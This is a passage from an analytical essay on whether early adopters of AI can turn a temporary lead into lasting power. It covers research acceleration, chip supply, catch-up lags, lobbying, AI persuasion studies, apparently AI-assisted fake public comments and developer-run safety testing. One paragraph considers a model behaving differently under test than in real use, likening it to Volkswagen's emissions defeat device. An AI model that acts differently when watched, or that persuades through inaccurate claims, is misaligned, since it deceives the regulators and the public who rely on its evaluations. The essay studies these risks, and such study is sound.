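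The result changes when there are several rivals. Suppose five followers each have half the leader's capacity. If *m* = 1, the leader gets two-sevenths of the prize, or 29 per cent, whether or not the followers cooperate. If *m* = 3 and the followers compete separately, the leader gets 62 per cent. But if they pool all their capacity, the leader faces an opponent two and a half times as strong and gets only 6 per cent. Real coalitions lose some capacity to disagreements, but the example helps explain why powerful companies can lose political fights.

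The contest function is also an illustration. Nobody knows *m* for a public consultation or a merger review. The formula also assumes that the capacity is useful in the contest, but an insurer's skill at detecting fraud, for example, may not help it persuade a judge.

### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI developer could widen its lead by using its AI to build better AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's measured research and development. How far a developer's lead could widen this way depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one.

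Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. Leaving out some refinements, the condition is

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1.

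The return to research measures how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, and estimate the effect of better algorithms on the ECI at about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one ECI point higher must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

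Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is a compound gain of about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the feedback even further below the threshold, but they also think the feedback has been getting stronger.

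In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Some evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful in research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

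However, AI may make the easy improvements and then get stuck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that many observers think AI agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. A METR test described by The Decoder fits this view. People had made a program that trains a small language model 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a late version, and they made only small contributions. This may be partly because there was little left to improve, since METR estimates that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement.

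Feedback below the threshold can still speed up a developer that keeps adding people and computing power. Rivals with similar AI would speed up too. A follower may then stay four months behind while *D* shrinks, so the gap in capacity grows. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even developers with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in power.

They also think that AI progress is likely to speed up first on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A developer might then gain a large lead in optimising code without getting any better at predicting how a parliament will vote.

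### Profits, chips and electricity

A lead can also grow through ordinary business. A better model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help to produce a better model. Cunningham and colleagues say this is self-evidently happening already and report that AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But most of the money developers spend comes from investors, not customers, so a follower can also raise money if it convinces investors that it will catch up.

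Raising money for expertise is harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing on experiments and only 10 per cent on the final training of its models. A rival that learns which method worked can skip many of the failed experiments, so following is cheaper than leading. But the rival misses what OpenAI's staff learned from those failures, which may help the staff choose the next experiment.

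Chips are a more serious obstacle for followers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated the supply chain is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use. If each supplier *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of the market, then

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*ᵢ².

A single supplier scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

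| Part of the supply chain | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to different models. It leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, so it may well make the market look more competitive than it is. The result also changes when Akimitsu groups developers by country. By country, the index for producing frontier models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because the United States and China produce nearly all of them.

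Concentrated supply doesn't automatically favour early adopters. The Dutch company ASML, which makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, has no obvious reason to prefer a chipmaker whose customers adopted AI first. But when chips are scarce, a follower may be unable to buy enough at any reasonable price, while a leader with long-term contracts keeps its supply. Akimitsu adds that many raw materials are such a small part of a chip's cost that a higher price hardly matters, but production would stop without them. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and banned its export to the United States in 2024. A state that controls such an input can use it to protect its own lead or end another country's.

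Companies that requested electricity early have an advantage over those that request it later. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Both problems slow the leaders' expansion, but they may hurt followers more if those followers have not started building. A company with a working data centre keeps that advantage after its current model is out of date.

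### Models that only selected users can get

Followers usually catch up by buying what the leader has, but some of the most capable systems are not for sale to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities in that field.

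The companies have a good reason for these limits, since a model that finds weaknesses for a bank's security team would also find them for a thief. But anyone left out stays behind for as long as the restriction lasts. A company with access can repair its systems using a tool that its competitors, and perhaps its regulator, don't have. Restricted access also slows imitation, because developers often improve their models by training them on answers from a rival's model, which they can't collect without access.

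Developers' own staff tend to get new models first, as Sumner did when he ported Bun. According to a chart published by OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from around $150 a day in early July 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when employees got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it for about five weeks before the first customers did. But spending could have risen for other reasons, such as a more generous budget.

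### How quickly others catch up

The best evidence on how quickly rivals match a leading model comes from models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January, open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

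The lag between leading closed models and open-weight models has varied. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but a capable open reasoning model appeared only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

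These figures may be too low. Developers can train their models on a test's questions if they are public, and a model may then do better on the test than at real work. The estimates also start from a closed model's release, so they leave out the weeks or months when only the developer could use it.

At the estimated 9 per cent per ECI point, an eight-point lead would roughly double research productivity (1.09⁸ is about 2). A developer with the best closed model could therefore do AI research up to twice as productively as one with the best open model. The true ratio is probably lower, because the 9 per cent estimate is probably too high. The estimate also applies only to AI research, not to running a hospital or a ministry.

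Leading models don't stay in front for long either. In Epoch AI's table, the highest score passed between OpenAI and Google four times from August 2025 to April 2026, and no model stayed first for as long as four months. The scores are too uncertain to settle the exact order, but neither company was clearly ahead for long. An organisation that can switch suppliers may therefore gain more from switching than from choosing the right one at the start.

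The price of a given level of AI performance also falls quickly. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use a cautious estimate of a ninefold fall each year. They argue that developers with small budgets will eventually have models nearly as good as the best, because each increase in computing power improves a model by less than the one before.

Their argument rests on a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. With computing power *C*, the loss is

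*A* × *C*^(−0.155) + *L*₀,

where *A* is a constant and *L*₀ is the part that no amount of training can remove. (These letters have nothing to do with the capacity and lag in the earlier formulas.) Gundlach and colleagues assume that better hardware and algorithms make everyone's money go about four times as far each year. A small developer spends $1,000 on training every year. A leader starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 each year.

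The gap in loss between the leader and the small developer grows at first, peaks after a little over three years, and then shrinks. By the tenth year the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap in loss is less than half its peak. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057 the gap takes about ten years to peak.

Evidence from real models partly supports the idea that cheap models catch up with the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models had come very close to the best on a standard test of knowledge. This may be partly because the test has a maximum score, which limits how far ahead the best models can get. When they grouped models by size instead of price, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, though the data were poor.

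Gundlach and colleagues name two cases that their model may not cover. First, developers now train AI on its own output and through trial and error, so models are no longer limited to imitating human text. Second, in direct competition, a small difference in ability can decide who wins, as in a running race. The contest function gives the same result when *m* is large. If *m* = 20, for example, a 10 per cent advantage yields 87 per cent of the prize.

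Cheap models may also do little for people who lack the means to use them. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open models may fail to spread power if making money from them requires capital. A small law firm can download the same model as a large one, but it still needs computers to run the model and someone to connect it to the firm's files. Even if the model is free, the firm also has to reorganise its work to make good use of it.

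### Latecomers among countries

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialise late can grow faster than the pioneers did. They can import the newest machines without spending the decades that others took to develop them. Similarly, a city that adopts AI in 2027 can skip the systems that other cities bought in 2024 and may by then be struggling to replace.

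Gerschenkron thought latecomers could catch up only if they had powerful institutions to gather capital, such as large banks in Germany and the state in Russia. A country that catches up this way reduces the concentration of power among countries but may increase it at home. The same could happen with AI if a government gives one national company most of the country's chips.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions how much being first matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, even if another country leads the newest industries. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the wide adoption of new machine tools by American manufacturers and to the many engineers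 who could work with them. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which excelled in electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

If Ding is right, a country may gain more lasting power from having thousands of firms and public offices that know how to use AI than from having the best AI developer. Training engineers and changing habits across an economy takes decades, so a country that is behind in using AI can't catch up with one large purchase.

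Ding studied a few great powers over long periods, so the findings are weak evidence about whether a two-year lead helps a single bank. AI might also break the historical pattern by doing much of the work that earlier technologies needed engineers to do. But organisations still depend on people to decide how their work should change.

### Companies that invested early

The most relevant long-run study of individual companies is *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson. They used employees' CVs and job advertisements to estimate how much American companies had invested in AI, then compared the companies' growth from 2010 to 2018 with the increase in the share of their staff who had AI skills.

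Companies that invested more in AI grew faster. Investment one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 20 per cent more growth in sales over the eight years, and nearly as much additional growth in employment. The growth came mainly from new products. Babina and colleagues found no clear improvement in productivity.

Fast-growing companies can afford to hire more AI specialists, so growth might have caused the investment in AI. To address this, Babina and colleagues used companies' ties to universities that were already strong in AI, which made specialists easier to hire when demand rose. AI investment was still associated with growth, although these universities may help nearby or connected companies grow in other ways.

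The gains went mostly to companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. This is some of the best evidence that early investment can widen existing differences between companies. But an industry is often much broader than the market in which companies compete. Akimitsu cites research by Benkard and others, which found that concentration in the typical narrowly defined American product market fell between 1994 and 2019, even though many studies of whole industries had found an increase. A company can therefore become much larger without facing less competition for any particular customer.

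The data also end four years before the release of ChatGPT. A company that wanted AI then usually had to hire people who could build it, which favoured large employers. In McKinsey's survey, large organisations have recently moved further ahead in deploying AI agents, even though small companies can now rent a frontier model by the month, which should have helped them catch up. The effect on performance still seems small. Cunningham and colleagues report that executives in the survey by Yotzov and others expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That average could hide large gains at a few firms, and the executives may be wrong.

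### When a temporary lead is enough

A temporary lead is enough when the leader can use it to win something that lasts. This is easier when the contest strongly rewards being better, the followers don't work together, and nobody can easily reopen the result. A long-term contract for scarce chips meets these conditions fairly well, but a monthly subscription doesn't, since customers can leave as soon as a rival offers something better.

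A four-month lead may be enough for an AI developer to secure chips and electricity, or to find weaknesses in other people's software before the owners can fix them. On present evidence, it is not enough to keep the market for models, because rivals catch up quickly and customers can switch. That would change if AI research became self-sustaining, or if developers stopped selling their best models.

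Companies that use AI may keep a lead for years if it comes from reorganisation or from data that nobody else has. But their rivals have strong reasons to copy them, and get another chance each time customers choose a supplier. Such a lead is most valuable before a single large decision, such as the award of a 20-year contract to run a city's water supply.

Leads over regulators and other overseers could last longest, because competition doesn't force an overseer to catch up. The rigid schedules described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also leave an overseer further behind as the industry speeds up. During a regulator's two-year review, an industry whose capacity doubles every twelve months grows to four times its original capacity, and one whose capacity doubles every six months grows to sixteen times.

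Governments can gain from an even shorter lead. A government that is better than its opponents at watching and persuading people in the few months before an election may win several years in office. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid technological change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. Gundlach and colleagues expect AI to spread widely in the end, but they also describe a period in which a few large organisations are far ahead. They think that trusted organisations could use that time to develop safety procedures, but that small groups could also use it to gain power.

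## Influence through knowledge: supplying what rule-makers rely on

A company well ahead of its regulator knows things the regulator needs to know. Officials writing rules about a technology they barely understand will usually ask someone who works with it, and the answers affect the rules. Premise 4 holds that early adopters can turn their capacity into influence over rules. Supplying knowledge is probably the most ordinary way to do this, because it requires no threats or payments and often meets no opposition.

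### Capture, advocacy and advice

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation themselves, because a government can keep out new competitors or hold back a rival product. Many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where lorries competed most directly with railways.

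Suppose a rule earns each of four companies $50 million and costs each of 100 million customers $3. The customers lose $300 million in total, while the companies gain only $200 million. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly any customer will read the draft rule over $3. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to those same companies for it.

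*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly than Stigler did, as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad policy that officials devised on their own is therefore not capture, nor is a good policy that a company asked for.

If a developer shows a regulator that a proposed safety test misses the main danger, and the regulator adopts a better test, that is a justified use of expert advice. If the developer campaigns against any test, that is advocacy, and it leads to capture if the regulator gives in and the public is worse off as a result. This doesn't require corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. The official may sincerely believe what the developer says.

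Capture is hard to prove, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals. Premise 4 is easier to test because it requires evidence of influence but not of harm to the public interest.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their main aim were to change minds. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists instead help these allies do more of what they already wanted to do. Legislators care about many more subjects than they have time for, so lobbyists give them research, political intelligence and labour.

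A simplified version of the idea fits in one line. If a legislator's office has *H* hours for a subject, each bill takes *h* hours of work, and a lobbyist supplies *s* of those hours, the office can prepare

*H* / (*h* − *s*)

bills. With 120 hours and 40 hours per bill, it can prepare three. If a lobbyist does half the work on each, it can prepare six. The legislator's opinions haven't changed, but she now does twice as much on the lobbyist's subject, and subjects without a lobbyist get no such help.

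An anonymous senator quoted in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) says that without interest groups he could not consider all the important nuances of so many issues. He also checks their claims independently and asks them who disagrees. If a group leaves out a major objection, he tells its members that he will immediately discount their view. This is one account from a preliminary study of twelve decision-makers, but it shows that a legislator can rely on lobbyists' work without simply believing them.

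### What AI could add at each stage

A company first has to find the proposals that matter to it. A lawyer who spent half an hour on each of 5,000 bills would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. AI agents could read them all in a day and pick out the few that affect the company, including a bill on another subject that contains an awkward definition. The company can then approach the bill's sponsor before the sponsor has defended the text in public.

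Companies can next draft amendments, where a few words can decide who has to comply. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. With AI, a company could draft twenty versions of such a threshold and check which of its products each would cover. A busy legislator might see only the version the company preferred, along with a sensible explanation for it.

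AI can also tailor the explanation. An agent could read legislators' speeches and votes, then write a memo about rural hospitals for one and a memo about export earnings for another. When an agency opens a public consultation, the company could answer every question in detail, and its suppliers and trade associations could each send a separate response. AI could also write thousands of letters for members of the public to sign, each worded differently, which would defeat a filter that looks for identical letters.

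The hypothetical insurer's reply was so useful to its supervisor because it drew on the operating data the insurer had as an early adopter. Rivals can't buy that data, although they can buy the same tools for reading and drafting.

AI also speeds up only part of a lobbyist's work. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned private meetings and salon dinners, and one said elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. A company with a finished memo can still wait weeks for a meeting.

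### What experts report about influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at think tanks, universities and advocacy groups, but they also included a current and a former congressional staffer. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

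| Channel | What it means | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, events and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from a reputation for expertise or success | 7 |
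| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or other benefits | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official work | 1 |

Several of the most frequently mentioned channels of influence depend on knowledge. For example, a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, which it always knows better.

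The counts don't measure how much each channel changes policy. The sample was small, the list may have prompted some of the answers, and none of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviews were also about the AI industry's influence, not influence that companies gained by using AI.

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed Stigler's scenario, in which established companies use strict rules to keep out competitors.

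*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 cases that fitted one or more of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common patterns involved narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law. The study documents what companies did or said, but a case can fit a pattern even if no rule changed. Because the study covers events likely to attract lobbyists, it can't show how common such behaviour is at other times.

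*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks directly for one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical information. If so, companies' submissions to public consultations should contain more evidence than other people's. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related consultations by American federal agencies and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

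In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. When businesses cited research by their own staff, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

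This is good evidence against the idea that companies win by citing the most sources to officials. It is weaker evidence against influence through exclusive knowledge, because a developer that reports how often its own model fails may cite nobody, since nobody else has the figure. The trade associations also cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the detailed argument to their associations.

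Even a well-informed comment may not change a rule. Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a comment to protect themselves in court, then reject it. But other research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. In a survey, former US Environmental Protection Agency officials also said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

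### Persuading voters and persuading legislators

AI might help a lobbyist persuade people who do not already agree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 6,923 people. A website randomly matched each participant with a human or an AI for a text conversation, without revealing which. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

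The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some had a lot of help. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many came back after coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
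|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

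In the fourth experiment, participants could give real money, part of a £1 bonus, to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

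These results seem unlikely to carry over to legislators. The participants were online volunteers with little to lose by changing their minds, and they typically talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes. Legislators have made promises, answer to a party and to voters, and can ask staff to check a claim. Lobbyists also see the same legislators for years and may lose access if they mislead them. According to Hall and Deardorff's theory, much lobbying isn't persuasion in the first place.

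Some of the findings could still apply to legislators. The AI's lead was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), so knowing the subject may not protect a legislator much. A short-lived effect can also be enough if the vote is next week. The public is probably the easier target, though. A campaign that persuades voters by text message, and helps them write to their representative while they are still persuaded, does not have to convince the representative that its arguments are right.

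### Twenty thousand emails in California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California, voted on rules setting fees for new gas heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Items on the board's agenda usually attract fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

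A public affairs consultant had organised the emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility, but he did not say who had paid for the campaign. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology.

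Despite that headline, nobody has established that AI wrote the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that the company offers AI tools to personalise messages. He had earlier said that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. That is about one email for every 25 people, which is a possible response rate.

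The agency asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had sent the emails, and five replied. Two said they had, and three said they knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false, but even three false emails in an official record are alarming.

The effect of the emails is also uncertain. The consultant said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he had a reason to exaggerate. Almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to take the board to court. The vote was so close that any of these could have affected the outcome.

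Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written letters sent in their names to air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area. The letters were sent through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, and the group behind the campaign also denied using AI. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails about a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them.

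These cases are reasonable evidence that organised groups can flood a small agency with messages, some of which may be false. They only weakly support the claim that AI gives an early adopter more influence, because AI's part in them is unproven and people forged public comments long before language models existed. AI would mainly make such campaigns cheaper and harder to detect.

### Measurements that only the developer can make

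Regulators of frontier AI depend on companies for basic facts about what AI models can do. Suppose a law says that a developer must take extra precautions if its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Usually the developer is the one who finds out whether it can. It has the model months before release, can run it without safeguards, and employs people who know how to get the best performance from it. To repeat the work, a regulator would need access to the model, computing power and staff with similar skills.

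A developer can therefore influence a decision through its choice of tests. It may pick one that the model is unlikely to fail, stop once the results are reassuring, or leave unfavourable results out of its report. Honest developers also have to make choices about testing, and these can become the standard way of measuring a risk because nobody else has proposed another. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also complained about missing information, such as what data companies use to train their models.

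A legal duty to disclose doesn't entirely solve this. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to judge whether a system is transparent. For example, the regulator may receive 200 pages of test results but have no one who can tell which test is missing.

Outside evaluators can check part of this. Anyone can repeat a published test on a model that is on sale, although the public version may have safeguards that the developer's staff can switch off. Evaluators who have access before release can try to make the model do dangerous things. If they succeed, they have proved that it can, but if they fail, someone more skilled might still succeed.

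Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. If a model does something harmful in a share *r* of cases, the probability that *n* independent tests all miss it is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

If a model caused harm in 1 per cent of uses, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 tests would be about 5 per cent. So 300 clean results make a rate above 1 per cent unlikely, but a rate just below that would still mean thousands of harmful cases in a million uses. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

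That assumption failed with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised official laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission because anyone can obtain a car. But an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased AI model or how the developer's staff use it.

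Some developers cooperate with outside reviewers, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its February risk report. A reviewer can show that a company's evidence does not support its conclusion. But if the company can choose the reviewer and withdraw access, a regulator that relies on the review still depends on the company.

### If everyone has the same tools

Small groups and legislators can use AI too, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it will concentrate this kind of influence. A tenants' association with no lawyer could use it to find the clause that affects its members and propose a workable amendment. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

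Legislators' staff may gain even more. If AI reduces the time needed for a bill in the subsidy example from 40 hours to 10, the office can prepare twelve bills without a lobbyist, and outside help matters much less. Staff could also use AI to find the objections a lobbyist left out, as the senator does by asking. They would still lack facts that only the company has, and they would need to use the tools well enough to notice mistakes.

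Early adopters will also face organised opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will threaten the interests of lawyers, media companies, universities, healthcare providers and many others, who may try to influence a regulator themselves. These groups already know how to lobby. A legislator who hears from both AI developers and doctors is less dependent on either, though the resulting rule may suit those two groups better than it suits patients.

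AI suppliers may keep an advantage even when their users have equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that, if both sides in a dispute rely on the same models, the developer could favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Their experiments did not test this.

Officials may also ignore a flood of submissions. Tran and colleagues excluded copied letters from their analysis because earlier research had found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final federal rules. The California vote may be an exception because the board was local and unused to so many submissions. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) reports that state senator Christopher Cabaldon asked at a hearing how a small government could find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours.

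California has since passed Cabaldon's bill, which forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a public agency. Agencies also need not treat messages from AI as if people had sent them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). If CiviClick did not use AI, as it says, the ban would not have covered its campaign. Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026) says that from January 2027 people may still use AI to request public records, but only at a volume and frequency consistent with ordinary human participation.

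Ignoring mass submissions makes it harder to gain influence by sending thousands of comments, but it can hurt residents more than companies. A company whose letters go unread can still send a lobbyist to explain its data in person. For many residents, a written comment is the only practical way to take part, and an official who has learned to distrust written comments may dismiss theirs along with the false ones.

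## Influence through practice: company procedures that become rules

A company can also influence rules without contacting policymakers, by being the first to deal with a new problem. It devises a procedure, and companies that meet the problem later copy it because it exists and seems to work. When lawmakers take up the problem, often in a hurry, they find that the industry already follows this procedure and write it into law.

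J.P. Morgan had this kind of influence in the 1990s. Its managers wanted a single daily figure for how much the bank might lose on its trading, so its staff calculated "value at risk", the amount that trading losses should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. The bank published its method in 1994, and many others adopted it. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for supervising banks, let banks use their own value-at-risk models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. But value at risk does not measure how large the losses are on the worst days. After the 2008 financial crisis the Committee looked for a better measure, and it adopted one in 2016.

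Early adopters of AI will often be in J.P. Morgan's position. A bank that has let AI agents approve payments for two years will have limits on payment amounts, logs of each decision, and a rule for when a person must step in. A banking supervisor with a deadline for publishing guidance may well start from that bank's manual.

### Good practice and frozen choices

Many procedures deserve to become law. If experienced companies have found a safeguard that works, making it a legal duty protects the public from companies that would skip it to save money. But lawmakers can also end up requiring every company to copy choices that one company made for its own convenience or because of the technology it had at the time.

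In the earlier insurer example, the supervisor could require every insurer to be able to reconstruct an automated decision. That would codify good practice and let each company choose its own method. A rule that prescribed the first insurer's audit record would force its rivals to rebuild their systems, perhaps with no benefit to customers. But general rules are harder to enforce and leave companies to decide what they mean.

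Choices written into law do less harm if lawmakers can revise them quickly. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. The think tank worries that the EU may have committed itself too early to an approach that won't suit how AI develops.

### From company frameworks to the EU's code

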